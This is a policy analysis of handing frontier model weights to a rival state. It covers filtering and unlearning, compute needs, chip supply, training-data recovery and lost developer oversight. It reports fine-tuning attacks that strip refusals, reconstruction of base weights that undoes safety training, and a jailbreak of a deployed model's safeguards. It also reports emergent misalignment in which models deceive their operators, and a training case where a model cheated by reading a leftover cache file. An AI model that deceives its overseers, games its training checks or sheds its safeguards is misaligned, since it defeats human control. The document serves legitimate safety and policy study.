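GRAM also worked better with imperfect labels, which matters because nobody can label every document on the internet correctly. When half the training data had no labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

The evidence that deletion lasts is weaker than the evidence that filtering does. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens, about 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. They describe this as the budget of a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data or computing power. They don't know how the method interacts with later stages of training, including safety training.

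Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Dario Amodei nevertheless mentions modular training as a possible way to make open models safer. If modular training works on frontier models, a leader could send the recipient a copy without the virology module and keep the complete model at home. The leader would then have to guard the module closely, because switching a module back on restores the ability at once.

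### What these defences are worth against a state

None of these experiments gave the attacker a weapons laboratory's archives. OpenAI's test came closest, with a budget of several million dollars and skilled staff, and it removed the model's refusals. Training a model to refuse is close to worthless against a government that wants to undo that training, and the current tamper-resistant methods are only slightly better.

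Refusals may still do some good if the recipient chooses to keep them. A government might remove them from its military's copy but leave them in the one ordinary officials use, since it has its own reasons to stop an employee from getting help with a poison. But the state that handed over the weights would be relying on the recipient's self-interest and could not force it to keep the refusals.

Filtering is a more serious obstacle, mainly because of the data needed to reverse it. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. K3 uses about 15 times as many weights per token as those models, so the same attack on K3 might take around 500 chip-hours. A cluster of a thousand chips could do that in half an hour, ignoring overheads. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could easily run thousands,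 and argue that good data may be the bottleneck. Even the fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise.

A state with a past or present weapons programme can much more easily supply the knowledge that the leader filtered out of the model. It can draw on classified reports and the scientists who wrote them, and it can put those reports in the prompt without retraining the model. But such a state already has this knowledge, so the model only helps it use that knowledge faster. Filtering protects the leader better when the recipient has never had a weapons programme and would struggle to assemble the data. It also helps if someone steals the weights from the recipient before the recipient has put the knowledge back.

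Hacking is probably the hardest ability to leave out of a model. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing the program, and Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. In OpenAI's test, training gpt-oss specifically for hacking barely helped, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. A frontier model without those weaknesses might be a good hacker even if its developer had filtered every text on hacking out of the training data. A rival is also unlikely to accept a model whose programming skill the leader has removed.

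A leader deciding whether to transfer a model should therefore assume that the recipient will be able to use every ability in the weights. The leader can reasonably count on training-data filtering only to withhold narrow, specialised knowledge that the recipient doesn't already have.

### Making the model unsafe by accident

A recipient might want to change only one thing about the model while keeping it honest and obedient, which is harder than it sounds. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly across many subjects.

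In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer part of an explanation. They compared the models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that it had shifted in similar ways on the training prompts and on separate questions used to test behaviour. The training had apparently changed something the models use well beyond the narrow task. They also tried different training schedules, looking for one that taught the task without the wider damage, but found no strong examples.

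A state's security service might train the model to write malicious software or deceive foreign readers, and then find that the model also deceives its own operators. The service might not notice at first, because the bad behaviour shows up on some questions more than others. An early warning may be possible, since Zhang and colleagues could partly predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. But these are laboratory results, and they don't show how often a state's retraining would go wrong or how serious the damage would be.

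Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning models even on harmless data made them more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A transport ministry that adapted the model to plan railway timetables could unintentionally make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

The leader has reason to worry about this too, because an unreliable model inside a rival's armed forces is dangerous to both countries. The recipient could repeat the safety training and testing after each change, but it would need suitable data, methods and tests. If the leader supplied them, the recipient's copy would probably be safer, but the leader would also give away some of its know-how.

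## How far can the recipient extend the model with its own compute?

A state that receives another's model weights can train the model further, use it to teach smaller models, and write software that extends what the model can do. Modest improvements take far less computing power than training the original model did, though large ones can require a lot. The recipient's supply of chips also limits how many copies of the model it can run.

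### Continuing the training

In continued pretraining, the recipient resumes the first stage of training with new text. A navy might add maintenance manuals and decades of patrol reports.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. About two of those, a multiplication and an addition, are for running the model. The other four are for calculating how to adjust each weight. For a model like K3, the rule counts only the parameters active on each token.

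Suppose the leader trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Training it on another trillion tokens would take the recipient 6 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth as many. On 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of their maximum, the original training would take three and a half days and the extra training about four hours.

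These figures are illustrative, but the total is realistic for a Chinese model. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The American model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, about 33 times as many, and training it would occupy the same 100,000 chips for nearly five months.

A transfer therefore saves the recipient most when the leader's model is too large for it to train. But if a larger model also has more active parameters, each extra token of training takes more compute. A recipient whose biggest training run matched Qwen3-Max's could use only 3% as much compute to extend Grok 4 as xAI, its developer, used to make it.

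The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A recipient would avoid the cost of the experiments behind the model it was given, but would need to run its own to improve the model much.

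### Training on new tasks

The recipient can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on tasks that a program can score, such as fixing software so that it passes tests. The model attempts each task several times, and training adjusts the weights to make the approaches that scored better more likely.

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, has done both kinds of training on another company's weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) says that Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its editor, with the same tools the model has when customers use it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that K2.5 was the foundation and said that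 Cursor was using it under an authorised commercial partnership.

| Test, as run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, but Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and had trained the model for the same kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot itself reported a score of 73.0 for K2.5, and the improvement over that score would be negligible. All three tests measure coding, so they don't show that the model improved at anything else.

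Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Cursor found that its model also became more likely to solve a task at least once in several attempts, which suggests that the training enabled it to solve some new problems.

Cursor's additions took far more than a twentieth of the compute used for the original training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes an employee's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor said 85% of the compute budget for the next version, Composer 2.5, went to extra training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% was the compute used to train the base model, Cursor's additions took nearly six times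 as much. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Starting from K2.5 saved Cursor only a minority of the compute, but it also meant Cursor didn't have to learn how to build a model of that size.

Continued pretraining also has diminishing returns. During Cursor's run, the model's error in predicting the company's code fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. If the same pattern holds, the recipient would have to double the extra training for each further reduction of the same size.

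The original model's size can also limit how far the recipient can extend it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company reused K2.5 for that version, with 25 times as many artificial practice tasks, but is training a much larger successor from scratch with ten times the total computing power. A state that wanted to go well beyond the model it received might eventually have to train a larger one from scratch too.

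Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to rebuild features deleted from a program, the model once recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring the training, which a state rushing to build a hacking tool might do less carefully.

### Smaller models and better tools

The recipient can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to make versions that run on a field laptop or cost less to serve to a million officials. Epoch AI compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with smaller Qwen models distilled from it. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion, which is not far above the 25% expected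 from guessing.

The smallest model scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. A small model can therefore do a narrow job well, but Epoch AI's essay concludes that a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same range of abilities. A ministry could distil a model to sort customs declarations, but would probably want the original to plan a research programme.

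The recipient can also get more out of the model without changing its weights. Composer 2 can search code, edit files, run commands and look things up on the web. When a job becomes too long for the model to process at once, it writes a summary and continues from that. Cursor trained the model to write good summaries, but a recipient could add a simpler version of this feature with ordinary software.

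The software around a model can considerably affect its performance. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 on Terminal-Bench with Cursor's software and 77.3 in OpenAI's reported result. Part of that gap came from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked three tasks that Cursor scored as zero. A state running its own copy could also connect the model to classified databases and laboratory equipment.

### How many copies can the recipient run?

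Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but while generating text it spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. If the recipient has 100,000 chips of about that speed and each achieves 10% of its maximum, they would produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second.

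The result is very sensitive to these assumptions, which are illustrative:

| Change to the example | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Chips achieve 3% of their maximum | 300,000 |
| Chips achieve 30% of their maximum | 3,000,000 |
| Only a fifth of the chips are in use | 200,000 |
| The model has 1 trillion active parameters | 100,000 |
| Each copy writes 500 tokens a second | 100,000 |

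The calculation also leaves out the extra work of handling long documents, which could reduce the number of copies considerably.

A million copies would be enough for some purposes. At 50 million tokens a second, the cluster would need 80 seconds to write the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. A few thousand copies might be enough to search a rival's most important software for security flaws. Giving every office worker in a large country an assistant that works all day would take many more than a million. A shortage of chips therefore protects the leader better against broad economic and military use of the model than against a few dangerous projects, which the recipient could prioritise.

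### China's supply of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese organisations had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of 20 million. The estimate includes roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents from legally imported chips, 452,000 from smuggled chips, 904,000 from Chinese-made chips and a million from chips in other countries that Chinese customers used remotely.

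The 100,000 chips in the example would be less than 4% of that total. If the recipient assigned a tenth of the total to the leader's model, it could run 2.8 million copies on the same assumptions. It could do this without buying any chips, by replacing weaker models it already runs.

A companion analysis by ChinaTalk started with the demand for Chinese AI services and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second method depends heavily on the share of China's stock operating at any moment. The analysis assumes 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%, and changing the assumed share by one percentage point shifts the total by about 186,000.

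Smuggling is another large uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

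China's chips are also scattered across data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as many. Scattered chips make it harder to train one very large model, but they are not much of a problem for running copies of a model, which can work separately.

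Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant chips than ordinary training is. For Composer 2, Cursor used chips in the United States and Europe to generate practice attempts, and sent those chips weight updates of only a few gigabytes each through ordinary cloud storage. This method suggests that China's remote chips could do much of the work of improving a finished model, although ChinaTalk doubts that China can use them for large training runs, given the communication delays.

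The leader can try to restrict this supply. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around its export controls by renting chips abroad (Haslam 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). If the rule cut off all the remote chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, China would lose over a third of its total. Complete enforcement seems unlikely, given how many chips smugglers have moved.

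China's own production won't make up the difference soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that its best chip is about half as powerful as an H100. That would add at most 750,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 25 times as much computing power that year, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. After a transfer, the leader and the recipient would have the same model, but the leader could run many more copies and train more ambitious extensions.

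### What people have built from other developers' weights

By March 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to Luong. Many probably involve only small changes, so the number is better evidence that models are easy to adapt than that adapting them produces strong new ones. Cursor's models are better evidence of what a well-funded developer can achieve.

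The best-known military example is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the team adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to answer questions about military matters and help with intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing the ban.

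ChatBIT seems to have been a modest project. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each was 500 tokens long, one pass through them would have taken a single H100 less than three hours. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this, and Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the data "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the team had achieved.

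Days after that report, Meta opened Llama to American military contractors (Fortune, 2024). China's military turned to DeepSeek and other domestic models, as procurement documents cited in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) show. Reuters counted a dozen 2025 military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, and linked DeepSeek's popularity to Beijing's wish to depend less on Western technology (Taipei Times, 2025). A March 2025 notice asked for a cybersecurity training system that would work with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

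ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that a military will ignore a licence, but weak evidence that foreign weights gave China much military power. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, warned that rival states could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and avoid some of the expense of training their own, but said that nobody knew how much difference this would make. China's later preference for DeepSeek suggests that the difference depends on how far the foreign model is ahead of what the recipient already has. An early Llama added little once good Chinese models existed, but a leader's best model might add a great deal.

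### Catching up and overtaking

Epoch AI's essay examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first can put a developer ahead, because the other two depend on work the leaders have already done.

To narrow the gap, a method also has to help the laggard more than the leader. According to the essay, poorer developers probably won't invent faster, since leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying takes time, and leaders can copy in return. Distillation favours the laggard and may cut the computing power it needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a major breakthrough could overturn its conclusion.

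A weight transfer is a stronger form of borrowing than any of these, because the recipient gets the whole model at once, with none of the losses of distillation. The leader gains nothing technically, since it already has the weights. The two are then level on that model, however large the gap was before. But the recipient still has to make its own improvements to get ahead, and the leader can make similar ones with more chips, so the broader point about catching up still holds.

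It is weaker in narrow fields, where Epoch AI's essay expects much bigger savings. Composer 2 scored far above K2.5 on the kind of work Cursor does, and slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2. A recipient that concentrated on naval warfare or chip design might likewise pass the leader in that field, especially if it had data the leader lacked. Luong argues that China's factories could provide such data. Companies there can use cheap open models in manufacturing and robotics, collect data from their use and train better models on it. American companies might find those advantages hard to match even if their general models remained superior, and chip controls would do little to stop this.

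The argument also assumes that the leader keeps improving its models. A leader that hands over its weights as part of a bargain may intend to slow down and spend more time on safety. If the recipient keeps training the model during that period, it could pull ahead even with far fewer chips. The leader would therefore need the recipient to limit further training of the model as well as the development of new ones. Inspectors would find a four-hour training run much harder to detect than a five-month one.

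## What can the recipient learn about how the model was made?

A recipient that wants to build its own successor to the leader's model needs to know how the leader made the original. The weights and the code that runs them show the model's design almost completely. With effort, the recipient can also recover some of the data from the later stages of training. It learns much less about the leader's training methods.

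### What the file and the code show

A weight file stores its numbers in blocks, usually labeled with a name and size. A reply in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that these names and sizes alone reveal much of the model's layout. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can count its layers and experts, see how precisely it stores each weight, and work out what share of the weights it uses on each piece of text. The inference code also shows the order of operations, the rule for choosing experts, and which intermediate results the model saves to avoid recomputing them.

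The code can reveal design details that the weights file doesn't. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, has 22 blocks of layers and passes text through all of them twice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, explains that such "looped" models reuse the same weights on each pass. A list of the file's contents would so show 22 blocks and no loop. ByteDance's Ouro is described as making up to four passes, with the option to stop early, but Raschka found that the released code seems to compute all four every time.

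A leader carrying out an agreed transfer would supply working code. Without it, someone with an unfamiliar weight file might struggle to run it. Another reply in the same discussion estimated that getting it to run would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was.

A transfer of frontier weights may reveal more about model design than public releases do. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was keeping the architecture and routing methods of its most advanced models secret. Outsiders still don't know whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a looped model. Raschka thinks it very probably is, and notes that open weights would let people check.

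He also thinks that Astra's performance comes mainly from better training methods and data. If so, a rival that received Astra could settle the question about its design without learning why it works so well. Knowing the design would still save the rival some experiments, because it would show which of many published ideas OpenAI had found worth using at full scale.

### Recovering the training data

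Chat models use special markers to show where a user's turn begins. Developers usually introduce these markers only in the later stages of training, so a model given only the opening marker tends to produce text like the examples it saw in those stages. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 this way, an open model whose developer also publishes its training data. They generated a million samples and searched the training data for the closest match in meaning to each. Many samples were near copies, such as the same multiple-choice mathematics problem with different wrong answers. A search for matching strings of characters would have found at most a tenth as many.

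The researchers then trained an unfinished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples and compared it with one trained on the original set, which was of similar size.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

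The trick also worked on data from reinforcement learning, which surprised Barbero and colleagues because this training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to repeat the questions. One model reproduced some of its practice questions word for word. In another test, they trained a model on 57,000 mathematics problems, extracted the same number of problems from it, and trained a fresh model on those. The two models performed about equally well on four mathematics tests.

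The retraining results are weaker evidence of data recovery than they look, because samples written by a capable model can be useful for training another model even if they match nothing in the original data. The near copies are better evidence. A recipient might not care, since it gets a usable training set either way, but it couldn't tell which samples matched the original data without having the leader's data for comparison.

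A recipient that also has the base model (the model before fine-tuning) can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to find the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. Training on any particular text would also move the weights in some direction, and texts that move them in the same direction are probably useful substitutes for the fine-tuning data.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested this on a small model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. They used the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights to pick 1,000 passages from 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, none of them from the real training data. A new model trained on those passages sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. On a harder task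 with 14 categories, the method reached 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data.

The same idea can reveal the proportions of a data mix. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on 5,000 examples at a time, with known shares of each category. They then estimated those shares from the weights before and after fine-tuning. The estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

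The method needs examples from the same sources that the developer used. These were easy to get for public datasets of news stories and reviews, but much of a frontier developer's fine-tuning data is private. Nobody has shown that either method works on a model close to the size of K3.

A leader can make both methods harder by keeping the base model to itself, but it should then also be careful about sending several versions of the finished model. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes how to reconstruct a base model from a small number of versions fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that takes little compute and changes the weights in a restricted way. The method recovered the earlier weights of a Mistral model very precisely, undoing its safety training. A single file wouldn't be enough, but a leader that sent separate LoRA versions for the recipient's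 health, transport and finance ministries might enable the recipient to reconstruct the base model.

The weights retain far less of the data from the first stage of training, because there is so much of it. OLMo 2's first-stage text takes up 22.4 terabytes, while its 13-billion-parameter model would fit in 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract nearly all of it. A recipient could use such tests to confirm that the leader had trained on a particular famous work, but not to reconstruct all the first-stage data.

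Weights can also contain stray clues about the training data. OpenAI says only that gpt-oss was trained on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Outsiders who examined the weights found unusually large values for some phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. The model could translate several of these phrases, so it had probably seen them in training. OpenAI's closed models use a similar vocabulary, so people could try the same phrases on them. These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI but don't help a competitor much.

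### Studying how the model works inside

The recipient can also use interpretability methods to try to explain the model's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Researchers usually run a model and record what happens inside, but recently they have also had one AI model read another's weights directly. Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra could often identify what small networks had learned to do. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated their experiments using Claude Opus 5.5, with more attempts and stricter controls.

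Claude located the component that copies earlier text in all 15 runs on small language models. In all six runs comparing two versions of a small Gemma model, it also identified the version that had learned to flatter the user, though these runs covered only three pairs of models.

Claude was much worse at identifying training data. Kundu trained three language models, one on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English, and Claude answered "English" every time. In the earlier study, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts. The two studies used different networks, so they don't show which model is better at this. K3 is about 10,000 times as large as the Gemma model, the largest in this part of Kundu's study.

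Finding a mechanism doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer produced it. In both studies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude each repaired a small Qwen model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space, but neither repair explained what had gone wrong in training. GPT-6 Astra removed an internal pattern that seemed to cause the repetition, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude adjusted the output stage instead and raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%.

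A recipient with the weights can also see the model's full output probabilities. Generated text shows only the token the model picked at each step, while the probabilities also show how it rated every alternative. A student model can learn from all those ratings. *Recover-LoRA* (2025) deliberately damaged a model's weights, then repaired the model by training it to match an intact model's probabilities on machine-generated text. The paper didn't compare this with training on the text alone, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities add. The probabilities would help a recipient move the leader's abilities into a model of its own design, but the recipient wouldn't learn from them how the leader created those abilities.

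### What stays with the leader

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. A company can lock its weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, the report lists 44 ways an adversary might obtain these insights. According to the report, access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

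Some of the most valuable know-how concerns the environments in which a model practises. Raschka describes how a developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to operate a computer, by showing it screenshots and letting it choose where to click or what to type. According to press reports he cites, OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for this purpose. After a transfer, the recipient would have a model that can use a Mac, but the tasks, the checking programs and the software connecting them would still be at OpenAI. Barbero and colleagues could recover mathematics problems because the question and answer are short pieces of text, which isn't true of a whole practice environment.

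Training settings, called hyperparameters, mostly disappear too, though some leave faint traces. For example, many developers shrink all the weights slightly at every training step, so the values for words that never appeared in the data may be a clue to how long training lasted. But to calculate this, the recipient would need to know roughly what those values were at the start, as well as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

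The weights also don't record what failed. Nanbeige's developers tried letting the two passes through their model share saved results, which halved the memory needed but made the model worse. They also found that a third pass added little and made training slower and less stable, and that converting an existing model into a looped one worked less well than training from scratch. Outsiders know this because the developers published it. With only the weights and code, a recipient could see that the model makes two passes but might spend months finding out why the developers didn't add a third.

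The recipient would also have to work out for itself how to run very large training jobs. According to Raschka, Nvidia's chief executive has said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 chips. In a cluster of that size some chips are always failing, and the software has to keep the others working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to steal than an idea that someone can explain in a sentence.

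One argument is that some insights are in certain respects worth more strategically than any single model. A model is useful immediately, while a better training method can improve every model its owner builds afterwards. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots practical. A rival that learned it early could have improved all of its own models, though it would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers. A large state with an AI industry has some of each, so the leading state has good reason to treat its methods as a separate asset in any negotiation over weights.

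### Models trained on their developer's own documents

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, says that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for models that were trained on the developer's internal documents or that keep learning while in use, because a thief could extract the company's secrets by asking them questions. One reader objected that questioning current models doesn't reveal how they were trained, and doubted that the training data contained the secrets.

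Work on data extraction suggests that Banerjee's general claim is a little too strong, since a recipient can recover quite a lot of later-stage data from some models. His claim about methods is better supported. How much his exception matters depends on what developers now put into their training data.

AI models do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards GPT-6 Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. This work puts a company's secrets into a model's weights only if the developer later trains on material that contains them, such as confidential memos, its own code or records of the model's research sessions. If a researcher only gives the model a memo to read, the weights stay the same.

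Developers have a strong reason to train models on their own past experiments, because doing so should make the models more useful to them. It isn't publicly known how many do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controls on using algorithmic insights as training data even at the second of their five security levels, which consists mostly of ordinary good practice. They also warn that a coding assistant trained on a company's entire codebase could reveal restricted methods to unauthorized employees. A foreign government that had such a model's weights could remove any training to keep secrets, then question the model for as long as it liked.

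The recipient might not get reliable answers from the model. Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise examples that appeared often or resembled earlier training data. A method used throughout a company's codebase is therefore more likely to be recoverable than one described in a single memo. The recipient would also have to distinguish what the model memorised from plausible inventions, and asking repeatedly might not help. In Kundu's experiment, Claude gave the same answer about training data 15 times and was wrong about two of the three models. The recipient could test promising answers with small training runs, which would still be cheaper than searching without hints.

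The exception probably matters most for models a laboratory has adapted for its own researchers, and less for those it sells to the public. A leader planning a transfer could leave its internal documents out of the training data for the recipient's version, as it could with dangerous biology, but it would have to decide this beforehand.

A model that is good at AI research could help the recipient learn the leader's methods even if it was not trained on any confidential documents. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast, and says that stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to catch up. The recipient could use such a model to design experiments and rediscover the leader's methods. The recipient would still need enough chips to run those experiments, but keeping the methods secret would protect the leader for less time.

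### Technical support

Along with the weights, a recipient would probably want help setting up the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi mentions reports that many people had set up gpt-oss incorrectly, which made it hard to judge its quality. A government that made political concessions for a frontier model would want to be sure it was getting the model's full performance.

That help could easily reveal more about the leader's methods than the weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can pass on an important insight, and the experts they consulted worried most about leaks through people. If the recipient's engineers ask why the model gets worse when they fine-tune it, a helpful answer might include the learning rate the developer uses, how it mixes old data with new, and which approaches it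 has abandoned. The recipient would keep this knowledge even if the help stopped, as China did when the Soviet nuclear specialists left.

The leader can limit what the recipient learns by helping only with running the model. It could send ready-to-use software, answer questions in writing after a review, and assign engineers who have never worked on training. This support would still reveal some techniques for running models cheaply, though the inference code may already show most of them. Helping with fine-tuning is riskier because the recipient's questions would be about training. Refusing that help would protect the leader's methods, but the recipient would be more likely to damage the model's behaviour by accident.

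## What oversight does the developer lose?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask the model to do. It can respond by blocking a request, closing an account, repairing a weakness, warning the victims of an attack or withdrawing the model. After a weight transfer, the developer can still do all this on its own servers, but not for the recipient's copy.

### What a developer can do while it runs the model

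Anthropic protects its strongest models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

Anthropic can improve a classifier without changing the model's weights. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 find software flaws despite its safeguards, and their report led to the government order that took the model offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more innocent coding requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had worked with the company on the changes before lifting its restrictions, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the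 shutdown. The weakness was minor, since Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, but the company could also have trained a new classifier to address a more serious one.

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and found that about two-thirds had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

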